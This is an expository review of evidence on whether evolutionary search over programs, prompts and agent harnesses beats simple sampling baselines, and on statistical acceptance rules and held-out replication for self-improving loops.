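### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two baselines. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three working programs chosen at random from the previous batch, along with their scores. High-scoring programs are no more likely to be chosen than others. The process starts again from scratch after ten batches.

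Each method got $20 of calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 models for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The methods used the same prompt, which contained minimal expert knowledge. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
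| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of distances between points ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
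| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Across nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat random sampling on five, tied on two and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, it won on three, tied on two and lost on four. Chance alone could easily produce either record. The comparison gives no sign that evolution is worth its complexity, but it doesn't establish that the simple methods are better.

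The comparison also covers only one budget. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve found one of 593. All three $20 searches fell far short of that, so the results don't show what a much longer search would do.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Single runs can mislead even when the evaluator is exact. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0017 between runs of its own evolutionary method on circle packing, about 20 times the gap between ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling in the table.

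Which method wins can also depend on how many runs each one gets. If a method's final scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ and follow a normal curve, the best of $k$ runs averages

$$\mu + \tau\,m_k,$$

so a method with more variable results can overtake one with a better average. Oved and colleagues saw this on a problem about sending data between clouds cheaply. A method called EvoX averaged 1.19 per run and its rival AdaEvolve averaged 1.50, but the best of 40 runs was 1.82 for EvoX and 1.59 for AdaEvolve. By the formula, EvoX would take the lead at about six runs. The figures for 40 runs are each method's single best result, so they are uncertain themselves. With an exact evaluator, a mathematician who wants one record might reasonably prefer the more erratic method. With a noisy one, variable scores could simply mean more inflation.

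### Hints and formulations

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known total, suggests circles of different sizes and recommends particular optimisation routines. In Gideoni and colleagues' runs, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in all three attempts with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a split favouring the default prompt this strongly would still occur 20% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

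Both baselines did worse with the expert prompt than with the minimal one. Random sampling reached 2.626 with the expert prompt, and sequential sampling reached 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. If so, a comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same prompt, because the prompt may be tuned to one of them.

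The setup of the problem mattered more than the choice of search method. In the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain bound as low as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a formula that has four adjustable coefficients, and every automated search lowered this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. All three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement almost 20 times as large as the one from search alone. Limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1 made the results worse, and all three methods stopped at the same total of 2.514.

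The search method can still matter when there is room left to improve. On a version of the uncertainty problem where scores could go well below 0.3482, Yang, Zhong and colleagues compared asking for several different programs in one reply with asking for them in separate calls. The average bound was 0.331 with one reply and 0.347 with separate calls. Both searches evaluated about 800 programs, and the difference was about four times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. This shows that one design choice helped an evolutionary search, but the comparison did not include a best-of-N baseline.

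### When it helps to build on earlier programs

ShinkaEvolve's own ablations (experiments that remove or replace one part of a system) favour evolution. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which program to edit. Always editing the original program, which they call best-of-N, did worst. Always editing the current best program improved results quickly but then stalled. Weighing each program's score against its number of offspring kept improving results for longest.

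These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues. The best-of-N version in the ablation had to reach a good packing by editing the same simple starting program each time. In the $20 comparison, a strong model wrote each program from scratch and could go straight to a sophisticated method. A search that makes small edits needs to build on its earlier programs, but this may be unnecessary when the model writes whole programs.

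Building on the best candidate so far matters most when the proposer can learn the task only from feedback. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this in 1,750 runs on nine prompt and programming tasks. They compared a loop that always revised the starting candidate with one that revised the best so far, under the same limit on evaluations. On the seven main tasks, held-out accuracy averaged 24 percentage points higher when the loop revised the best so far.

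Their test on 12 categories of banking questions shows why. The starting prompt did not name the categories, and each round of feedback showed four failures. After the researchers told the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, the version that kept its progress learned new category names from later rounds and reached 85.6%, while the version that always returned to the start knew only the four names from the first round and reached 31.7%. Yang and Shi acknowledge that most of their tasks suit a method that accumulates rules, because they deliberately left necessary rules out of the starting prompts. Real tasks with unwritten local conventions may be similar.

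Gideoni and colleagues also found that programs needed feedback. On ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, programs almost never ran without errors at first, so the researchers let both baselines, random sampling and sequential sampling, debug their programs. With 24 hours per competition, random sampling matched or beat AIDE, an agent that repeatedly improves its best solution, in only two competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six. AIDE and sequential sampling each earned medal-level scores in five competitions, and random sampling did in three.

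With 50 programs per problem, each of the simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests from ALE-Bench, a collection of hard optimisation problems from the Japanese site AtCoder.

A larger experiment on the same benchmark suggests that the best use of a budget lies between the two extremes. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem, about $4, and ran it three times on 40 contests. The budget counted every token, including those in calls that wrote no program.

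| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (the researchers' version) | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains that build on the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| Short independent chains | 54 | 1,560 |

In the last method, the model writes a program from scratch, revises it up to five times using test results, then starts over. This method beat best-of-N by 133 points. ShinkaEvolve did not beat best-of-N, partly because archived programs took up almost half of each prompt and left fewer tokens for writing new ones. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below the short chains that build on the best program. Carrying the best program from one chain to the next made no clear difference.

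The advantage of revising over sampling is less certain with other models and problems. It fell to 78 points with GPT-5.2 and 25 with Gemini 3 Flash. On ten newer contests, held after Claude Sonnet 4.6's published knowledge cutoff, best-of-N scored 75.2% and the short independent chains 73.2%, a difference well within the noise.

Evolution does clearly better in some settings. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares sampling with three versions of evolution on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, using ten runs of each method and 64 proposals per run. Sampling gained little after the first few programs, while all three versions of evolution kept improving.

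### Scaffolds chosen on 30 questions

A more basic problem with the evidence for evolving agent scaffolds is that the scores are noisy. ShinkaEvolve designed a scaffold that uses seven model calls to answer each AIME problem. Three "experts" each solve the problem, reviewers criticise the three solutions, and an "editor" writes the final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that this scaffold beat hand-designed ones, including majority voting.

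Gideoni and colleagues compared the search methods behind such scaffolds. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling each tested dozens of scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on the 30 questions from 2024 and kept the one with the highest average over three passes. The researchers then tested the winners on the 30 questions from 2025. Accuracy fell by more than ten points for every search method, and all the winners did worse than a majority vote over five or ten answers.

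The 2025 questions were probably harder, since majority voting also lost about five points. Selection can explain much of the rest. According to Gideoni and colleagues, getting the standard deviation of a five-answer majority vote down to 0.5 points would take more than 60 passes. That implies about 3.9 points for a single pass and 2.2 for an average of three. If 50 equally good scaffolds had similar noise, the best would look

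$$2.2 \times m_{50} = 2.2 \times 2.25 \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

better than it really was. Together with five points for harder questions, that gives a drop of about ten.

The researchers checked this by scoring the winning scaffolds ten times. The scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had recorded, and a change in difficulty cannot explain that drop. The ranking also disappeared. Random sampling had seemed to do best, but a single pass of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a single pass of the one from random sampling.

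The comparison of search methods has another weakness, which is that different models wrote the scaffolds. ADAS used GPT-4o, random sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of three models. The comparison with majority voting is more informative, because voting needs no search or answer key and stays within the same limit of ten calls per question. Even when the leading scaffolds from random sampling were re-tested before one was chosen, the search only found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote, which takes a few lines of code.

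### Five attempts or five harnesses

Wang and colleagues asked a similar question about harness evolution, giving each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Parallel sampling made five separate attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement revised the previous attempt. Harness evolution tried every task once, had a second agent rewrite the shared harness, and repeated this until it had tested five harnesses. A fourth method, harness scaling, rewrote the harness separately for each task.

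In the first experiment, no method had access to the unit tests, which check whether a solution works. With parallel attempts, the agent picked the best of its own solutions, and the other methods used their last attempt. In the second experiment, test results guided each revision and could be used to identify a successful attempt. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each.

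| Method | Solved without tests (%) | Solved in any of five attempts, with tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution with all three models, by an average of 4.9 points. Most of that average came from GPT-5.4, where the lead was 9.5 points, compared with 3.3 for Claude and 1.6 for GPT-5.4 mini. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since two measurements of GPT-5.4 mini with the unchanged harness differed by 2.5 points.

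With tests, five evolved harnesses together solved slightly fewer tasks than five attempts with the original harness. That gap came almost entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, but with GPT-5.4, harness evolution was two points ahead. The clearest evidence against harness evolution is that the harness itself improved little. A single attempt with the selected version solved only 69.7% of the same tasks, so repeated attempts account for most of the rise to 79.0%.

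Wang and colleagues doubled the number of attempts to ten for Claude Opus 4.6, and the results hardly changed. Without tests, parallel sampling solved 73.6% of the tasks and harness evolution solved 71.9%. On the 34 held-out tasks, the new evolved harness scored 0.3 points lower than the original.

### Is choosing answers with tests a fair comparison?

Parallel sampling's 82.0% comes from five attempts at each task and depends on having a way to recognise a correct solution. The evolved harness scored 69.7% with one attempt and no such help. Comparing the two scores is fair only if the claim is about solving these 89 tasks. It is fair in that case because evolving the harness used the same tests and just as many attempts.

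A reusable harness is instead meant to improve results on new tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) makes this point and measures its own gains only on held-out tasks and unfamiliar benchmarks. It also combines tasks from five benchmarks in each training batch, so that an edit has to work in several domains. The natural test of such a harness is to give the old and new versions the same number of attempts on held-out tasks.

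New tasks sometimes come with tests, as when a programmer writes a failing test before asking an agent to fix a bug. Running the agent until the test passes is then a simple and legitimate alternative to evolving programs. More often, the agent has to choose among its own attempts. The experiment without tests is closer to that situation, but it still lets parallel sampling make five attempts at each task.

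Developers pay for those attempts on every task, but they pay for harness evolution only once. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, evolution took $5 \times 89 = 445$ attempts. Sampling five times takes four more attempts per task than using a harness once, so a harness that raised accuracy as much as sampling would be cheaper after about 111 new tasks. Wang and colleagues' small held-out test did not detect such a gain, but Luo and colleagues' average gain of 11.2 points across seven benchmarks suggests that reusable improvements are possible.

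A developer can also combine the two approaches by making five attempts with an evolved harness. To decide how to spend a budget, the developer would need to see results for both harnesses with one attempt and with five.

### Games that reward a changing harness

The best results for changing the harness come from long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one the agent could extend with notes, skills and tools as it played. They used the 25 public games and allowed up to 2,000 actions per game.

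The average score rose by about 80% with both models, from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. If the games are treated as paired tasks, the standard errors of these gains are about 7 and 5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra could not reliably tell symbols apart visually. It wrote a tool that compared their pixels and finished all six levels in 256 actions. When it could write only notes, it was still stuck on the second level after 1,415 actions.

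The 80% figure depends partly on the baseline. The fixed harness was VISTA, an existing system, with its memory turned off. Adding skills and tools to the original VISTA, which already takes notes, raised the score by 31% with Claude and 47% with GPT. The budget also counted only moves in the game. With Claude, the agent that could extend everything wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times without using any moves. It is unclear how this agent and the fixed harness would compare with equal numbers of tokens.

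On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, each agent had 12 hours to play. Changing the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, an average gain of about 11%. The paired standard errors of these gains are about three points, so five games are too few to rule out chance.

Both game experiments changed the harness separately for each game and compared it only with sequential refinement. They are good evidence that, at least on ARC-AGI-3, an agent in an unfamiliar world benefits from building its own tools. Neither experiment tested whether a harness developed in one game helps in the next, or whether several independent attempts at the same game would have done as well.

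## Can a stricter rule for accepting changes prevent false gains?

Most loops that evolve prompts, programs or harnesses use a greedy acceptance rule, however they generate candidates. Stricter rules let through fewer useless and harmful changes. It is much less clear whether they also lead to a better final system, because a rule that rejects lucky candidates also rejects some good ones.

### Margins, second seeds and second looks

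The simplest stricter rule is to accept a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds a fixed margin. Suppose a candidate and its incumbent differ on 12% of 200 tasks. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent will exceed a four-point margin about 5% of the time, and one that is truly four points better will exceed it half the time. The right margin depends on the number of tasks. On 50 tasks, the same four-point margin would let through 21% of candidates that are no better.

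A developer can also measure the noise and set the margin accordingly. The agents in *AutoScientists* train models whose results vary with the random seed. If a change improves the score by less than the measured noise, the agents must confirm the improvement with a second seed before adopting the change. A useless change has an even chance of beating an accurately scored incumbent once, and a one-in-four chance of doing so twice. The protection is modest, but it adds little computation because only changes that looked good the first time need another run.

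An evaluation cascade spends more of the budget on the leading candidates. GEPA does this by screening candidates on small batches, and the Darwin Gödel Machine by testing its agents on progressively larger sets of tasks. Suppose a loop scores 20 equally good candidates on 16 tasks each, then re-scores the best three on 100 new tasks each. With the same noise as before, half of it specific to each candidate, the winner's new score will be about two points too high. Spreading the same budget evenly would give each candidate 31 tasks and make the winner's score about eight points too high. The cascade loses this advantage if the loop combines the lucky first scores with the new ones. It may also drop a good candidate in the first stage.

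Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in two. The loop picks the best candidate on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. If there is only one candidate and it is one standard error worse than the incumbent, the rule lowers its chance of acceptance from 16% to 6%. If the candidate is one standard error better, its chance also falls, from 84% to 58%.

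### A threshold based on how good proposals usually are

None of these rules takes account of how often the proposer has good ideas. A Bayes threshold does. The shrinkage formula estimates a candidate's true effect from its measured gain, the average effect of proposals $\mu$, the spread of their true effects $s$ and the measurement error $e$. If the errors are independent, the estimate is above zero when

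$$\text{measured gain} > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

If the average proposal lowers the score by two points, the true effects have a standard deviation of two points, and the error is four points, the threshold is eight points. With four times as many tasks, the threshold falls to two points. If the average effect is zero, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision.

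Hu and Tang estimated these quantities in pilot runs. For their smallest model on TREC, the first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction raised the score by an average of 5.6 points (spread 8.6), while later rewrites lowered it by an average of 9.4 points (spread 7.1). With 16 tasks and a typical amount of noise, the formula gives a threshold of about −5 points for the first generation and +12 for later ones. A negative threshold would mean accepting a candidate that scored slightly worse than the incumbent, so Hu and Tang also required a positive measured gain.

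They added this safeguard after an early version of the rule failed. That version estimated $\mu$ and $s$ from the loop's own history instead of a pilot. In one run, its estimate of the spread fell to zero while its estimate of the average effect was still positive, so it began accepting candidates that scored below the incumbent. The real gain fell from a peak of 18.4 points to 5.8. A pilot avoids this problem but requires scoring many candidates on a large set of held-out tasks.

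### Betting on each discordant task

PACE, the rule proposed by ZayxShawn, doesn't need an estimate of how good proposals usually are. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go to the next task.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
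4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

When the two versions are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to be a win as a loss, so the average multiplier is $(1.5+0.5)/2 = 1$. The expected wealth therefore stays at 1, even if the loop stops betting when it reaches 20. If more than 5% of equally good candidates reached 20, they alone would raise the average above 1, so at most 5% can. A candidate that is worse than the incumbent is even less likely to reach 20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which holds however often the loop checks the result, so the loop can stop early without raising the error rate.

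Eight straight wins are enough for PACE to accept a candidate, because they bring the wealth to $1.5^8 = 25.6$, above the threshold of 20. A candidate with 17 wins and seven losses, which passes McNemar's test, ends with a wealth of $1.5^{17} \times 0.5^7 = 7.7$. PACE would reject it unless the wins came early enough for the wealth to reach 20 before the end.

Because its bet size is fixed, PACE will usually reject small improvements, even with thousands of tasks. A loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant tasks. If 12% of tasks are discordant, this threshold corresponds to a true gain of about three points. PACE could detect gains below this with a smaller bet.

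ZayxShawn tested PACE on prompts for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 selection tasks and 120 separate tasks to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt included a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing that instruction was a large, known improvement. Over five seeds on grade-school arithmetic, greedy loops accepted about three changes per run. Depending on the model, 30% to 42% of these changes were false, meaning they did not raise accuracy on the separate tasks, and 10% to 33% lowered it. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

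The final accuracy gains differed less between the two rules. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 57 points under either rule. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much between seeds that chance could explain the difference. With a milder harmful instruction, the gain was 18 points with greedy acceptance and 14 with PACE.

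In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers at random. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 over three seeds. The largest model lost nothing even though all its accepted changes were false, so many false acceptances were harmless edits.

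These results support strict testing more than they support PACE in particular. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks also accepted only the real improvement in the first experiment and almost nothing in the second. Both experiments used one family of small models and one proposer.

### Controlling errors over the whole run

PACE limits the chance of accepting each useless candidate, so a run that tests 100 of them could still accept up to five on average. The proof also assumes that earlier results on the same tasks did not shape the candidate, which is rarely true in a loop that reuses its selection set.

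*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) accounts for the number of tests by giving each successive edit a smaller share of a single error budget. Sengupta does not prove that the full method is safe when the proposer can learn from earlier decisions.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a method called REUSE. The proposer can use development data freely, but all it learns about the selection set is which candidate, if any, the loop accepted in each round. Like the reusable holdout, REUSE limits what the search can learn, so the selection set can influence later candidates only through this history of decisions.

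With $K$ candidates per round and $p$ acceptances before round $t$, the number of possible histories is $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$. For eight candidates in the tenth round after two acceptances, that is 2,304. Each history leads to a particular set of candidates, so, as with SparseValidate, the possible comparisons form a fixed list. REUSE divides a total error budget of 5% among them and gives each comparison

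$$\delta = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

Half of this share goes to an exact paired test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. Because the shares total at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement.

The required evidence grows quickly as the rule becomes stricter. The table shows what several rules require when a candidate and its incumbent disagree on 24 of 200 tasks and the loop tests one candidate per round. The right-hand column gives each rule's chance of accepting a candidate that is truly five points better.

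| Rule | Wins needed, of 24 | Useless candidates accepted | Better candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13 | 42% | 98% |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 17 | 3.2% | 60% |
| PACE | 18, or fewer if they come early | 2.8% | 50% |
| REUSE, first round | 19 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5% budget shared equally over 100 tests | 21 | 0.01% | 5% |
| REUSE, tenth round after two acceptances | 24 | under 0.001% | 0.03% |

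With only 200 tasks, REUSE would therefore accept almost nothing after the first few rounds. A less cautious design could not avoid this entirely. Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold rules must increase the required evidence at a similar rate to stop a proposer that deliberately exploits past decisions.

The researchers tested the method on much larger selection sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed changes to a program that predicts the forest type of a piece of land. Each run had 200 rounds of up to eight candidates, and they judged every accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples. The table covers 30 runs for each combination of rule and selection-set size. "False" counts all accepted changes across those runs that did not improve held-out accuracy, and gains are in points.

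| Rule | Accepted per run, 2,000 | False | Final gain | Accepted per run, 10,000 | False | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% budget shared over 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

The highest rate of false acceptances was 20.7%, in a search that kept several leading programs at once. REUSE had no false acceptances among 274 accepted changes. Sun and colleagues call the McNemar rule "PACE-style", but it uses a fixed number of tasks and no betting, so the results don't measure PACE itself.

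REUSE matched the greedy rule's final gain, but the two methods differed in more than the acceptance test. REUSE built up drafts on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate only when it did clearly better there. In a separate set of runs, this left about four submissions per run to test on the selection set. The other methods showed the development results to their proposers but did not screen candidates this way. A version of REUSE without the drafts, which submitted one candidate every round, accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. It made no false acceptances, but it was so strict that it clearly missed many chances to improve.

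Another experiment isolated the test's effect more directly by cutting the development set to 500 examples and loosening the screening so that poor candidates would get through. Over ten runs, REUSE accepted 47 changes and rejected all nine submissions that didn't improve held-out accuracy. Without the test, the loop accepted six false changes. The final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

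### When greedy acceptance did as well or better

Hu and Tang's main study also compared acceptance rules over complete runs. The table shows the total number of accepted changes across each rule's 32 runs with 16 selection tasks. The other results are averages, in points. A harmful change is one that lowered the held-out score.

| Rule | Accepted changes | Harmful | Real gain | Inflation of final score |
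|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Bayes threshold from pilot runs | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance. The Bayes threshold ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points behind it and select-then-confirm 1.6 ± 1.2 points behind. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these two rules may be about as good as greedy acceptance, but a large advantage for either is unlikely. The Bayes threshold did worst on GSM8K, where it was based on a single pilot run. McNemar's test rejected most of the available improvement on TREC and ended 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points behind with the larger one. With 64 tasks, the gaps were smaller, but greedy acceptance still had the highest average gain, at 9.3 points compared with 7.7 to 8.6 for the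 other rules.

This comparison did not include PACE in its published form, which needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept a change. With 16 tasks, that margin is rare. In earlier runs with three seeds per setting, Hu and Tang tried a related betting rule that varies the size of the bet. It accepted no changes with 16 tasks, and with 64 it ended 1.8 to 9.5 points behind greedy acceptance on TREC.

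In the same study, Hu and Tang also found evidence for strict rules when each decision was judged separately. They took candidates from recorded runs and applied each rule to a fresh draw of tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes threshold raised it by 0.28. PACE, McNemar's test and select-then-confirm raised it by between 0.02 and 0.06, mostly by rejecting changes. With 128 tasks, greedy decisions gained 0.50 points on average and PACE gained 0.43, so PACE no longer had an advantage.

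### Why better decisions need not make a better run

One possible reason for the difference is lock-in, which can occur only when a loop reuses its tasks, whereas the single-decision test drew fresh ones. In a complete run, lock-in may therefore already make the loop accept fewer changes than intended, and a stricter rule would reduce that number further.

How much a decision matters also depends on when it comes. On TREC, rejecting a good first rewrite loses more than several small mistakes would later. An average over decisions gives that first choice the same weight as a late choice between two nearly identical prompts.

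A strict rule also works better when the available gain comes from one large improvement than from several small ones. ZayxShawn planted a single improvement of more than 50 points. On 40 tasks, such a change wins almost every task where the old and new versions get different results, so even a very strict rule will accept it. After that, there was little left to gain, and the best policy was to accept nothing more. Hu and Tang's loops had to build up natural gains over several changes. A true gain of five points on 16 tasks averages less than one extra correct answer, so a test that controls false acceptances will nearly always miss it.

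Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With thousands of examples, modest improvements can pass a strict rule, and REUSE lost nothing overall. Yet greedy acceptance reached the same final gain despite about 70 false acceptances at each size. Its worst single change lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for such losses.

Some evidence does favor stricter rules. *TAME* (2026) describes an acceptance rule called SAGE, which reportedly gave higher final scores than greedy acceptance in all 20 settings where its developers compared them. That is too consistent to be luck unless the settings overlapped heavily. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows a greedy loop losing its early gains in later rounds. A strict rule should help most in cases like this, where the system is already good and most further proposals would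 damage it.

Even a perfect test of each change against the current version may miss damage that builds up over many changes or is concentrated in one area. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) studied an agent that proposes rules to fix its own failures. Of 383 proposals rejected after a replay of past cases, 211 had improved the case that prompted them but worsened behaviour that the developers wanted to protect. Performance also declined as approved rules accumulated, although each had passed its own test. *TAME* notes that average scores can rise while the system gets worse at one category of task.

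### A better system or a more accurate report

A strict rule may also leave the loop's own score unreliable. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 tasks, select-then-confirm accepted fewer than half as many changes as greedy acceptance, but its final scores were still 13 points too high on average. The loop reused both halves of the selection set in every generation, so the confirming half soon stopped being independent. McNemar's test produced much less inflation, but mainly because it accepted only three changes in 32 runs.

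Correcting the reported gains requires a method other than a stricter rule. Hu and Tang found that the loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average across all the rules they tried with 16 tasks. Shrinking each accepted gain according to the loop's own estimate of its noise reduced this bias to 0.7 points. But the typical error for an individual run was still 10.7 points, because the correction removed too much from the large real gains on TREC and too little elsewhere. Scoring the first and current instructions on unused tasks was unbiased and more precise, with a typical error of 5.7 points for 64 tasks and 4.4 for 128.

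REUSE can guarantee a minimum gain from the selection set alone, but the guarantee is conservative. Its lower bounds held in all 60 runs of the main experiment. With 2,000 examples, the bounds for each accepted change added up to an average certified gain of 0.92 points, when the real gain was 7.02. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one certified 3.10 points. With 10,000 examples, the direct comparison certified 5.33 points of a real gain of 7.19.

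The choice of rule can depend on how much work each accepted change creates. A developer who only wants a good prompt can keep greedy acceptance and measure the result on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. If someone has to review, maintain or explain every change, a strict rule saves work even when the final score is no higher. In Sun and colleagues' runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE reached the same accuracy as greedy acceptance with about a quarter as many changes.

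## How should a gain be replicated on held-out tasks?

A developer still has to measure the final system's improvement on held-out tasks, whatever acceptance rule the loop uses. The evidence needed depends on whether the claim is about that system or about the loop that produced it.

### A protocol and its price

For example, a loop might run for 20 generations, try four candidates in each and score every candidate on 100 tasks. That comes to 8,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one version attempting one task. The table shows a replication of the loop's result.

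| Step | What it guards against | Extra evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Split the tasks three ways before the run | Search and test sharing tasks | 0 |
| Choose among five finalists on 100 fresh tasks | A final version that only got lucky in the search | 500 |
| Freeze the final version and the analysis | Picking whichever comparison looks best | 0 |
| Score the starting and final versions on 500 sealed tasks | Selection bias in the reported gain | 1,000 |
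| Rerun the whole procedure four more times | Mistaking one lucky run for a reliable method | 38,000 |
| Run a null control | Gains that the pipeline reports when nothing has improved | 9,500 |
| Test both versions on a second benchmark or model | Gains that depend on one benchmark or model | 1,000 |

The full protocol uses about six times the resources of the original run, nearly all of them for the reruns and the null control. A developer who only wants to know whether to use the new version can stop after the sealed test, at 1,500 evaluations.

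The three-way split has one set of tasks for the loop's search, a second for choosing among the finalists, and a third that is held back until the end. Related tasks, such as bugs from the same repository, should all go into the same set.

Along with the final prompt or program, the developer freezes the model version, the time limits, the grader, the main comparison, the number of reruns and the treatment of crashed runs. Hu and Tang wrote such a plan and listed their departures from it. One of their 336 runs stalled in its sixth generation because a machine ran out of memory, so they reran it from scratch. They also compared the Bayes threshold with greedy acceptance using a simpler test than planned, which gave a p-value of 0.062 instead of 0.054. Because they wrote the plan first, readers can see that neither change mattered much.

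Researchers also have to choose the starting version without looking at its held-out score. When Hu and Tang restarted their loop from a good instruction, they had four earlier runs to choose from. Taking the instruction with the best held-out score would have made the starting point look too good and later gains too small, so they fixed the choice in advance. The instruction they used turned out to be the weakest of the four on TREC, scoring 63.5% while the others scored 66.0% to 68.5%, which may have made the later gains look slightly too large.

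The sealed test then compares the two versions task by task. Suppose the test has 500 tasks, and the final version solves 70 that the starting version fails, but fails 20 that the starting version solves. The net gain is 50 tasks, or 10 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 13.6 points.

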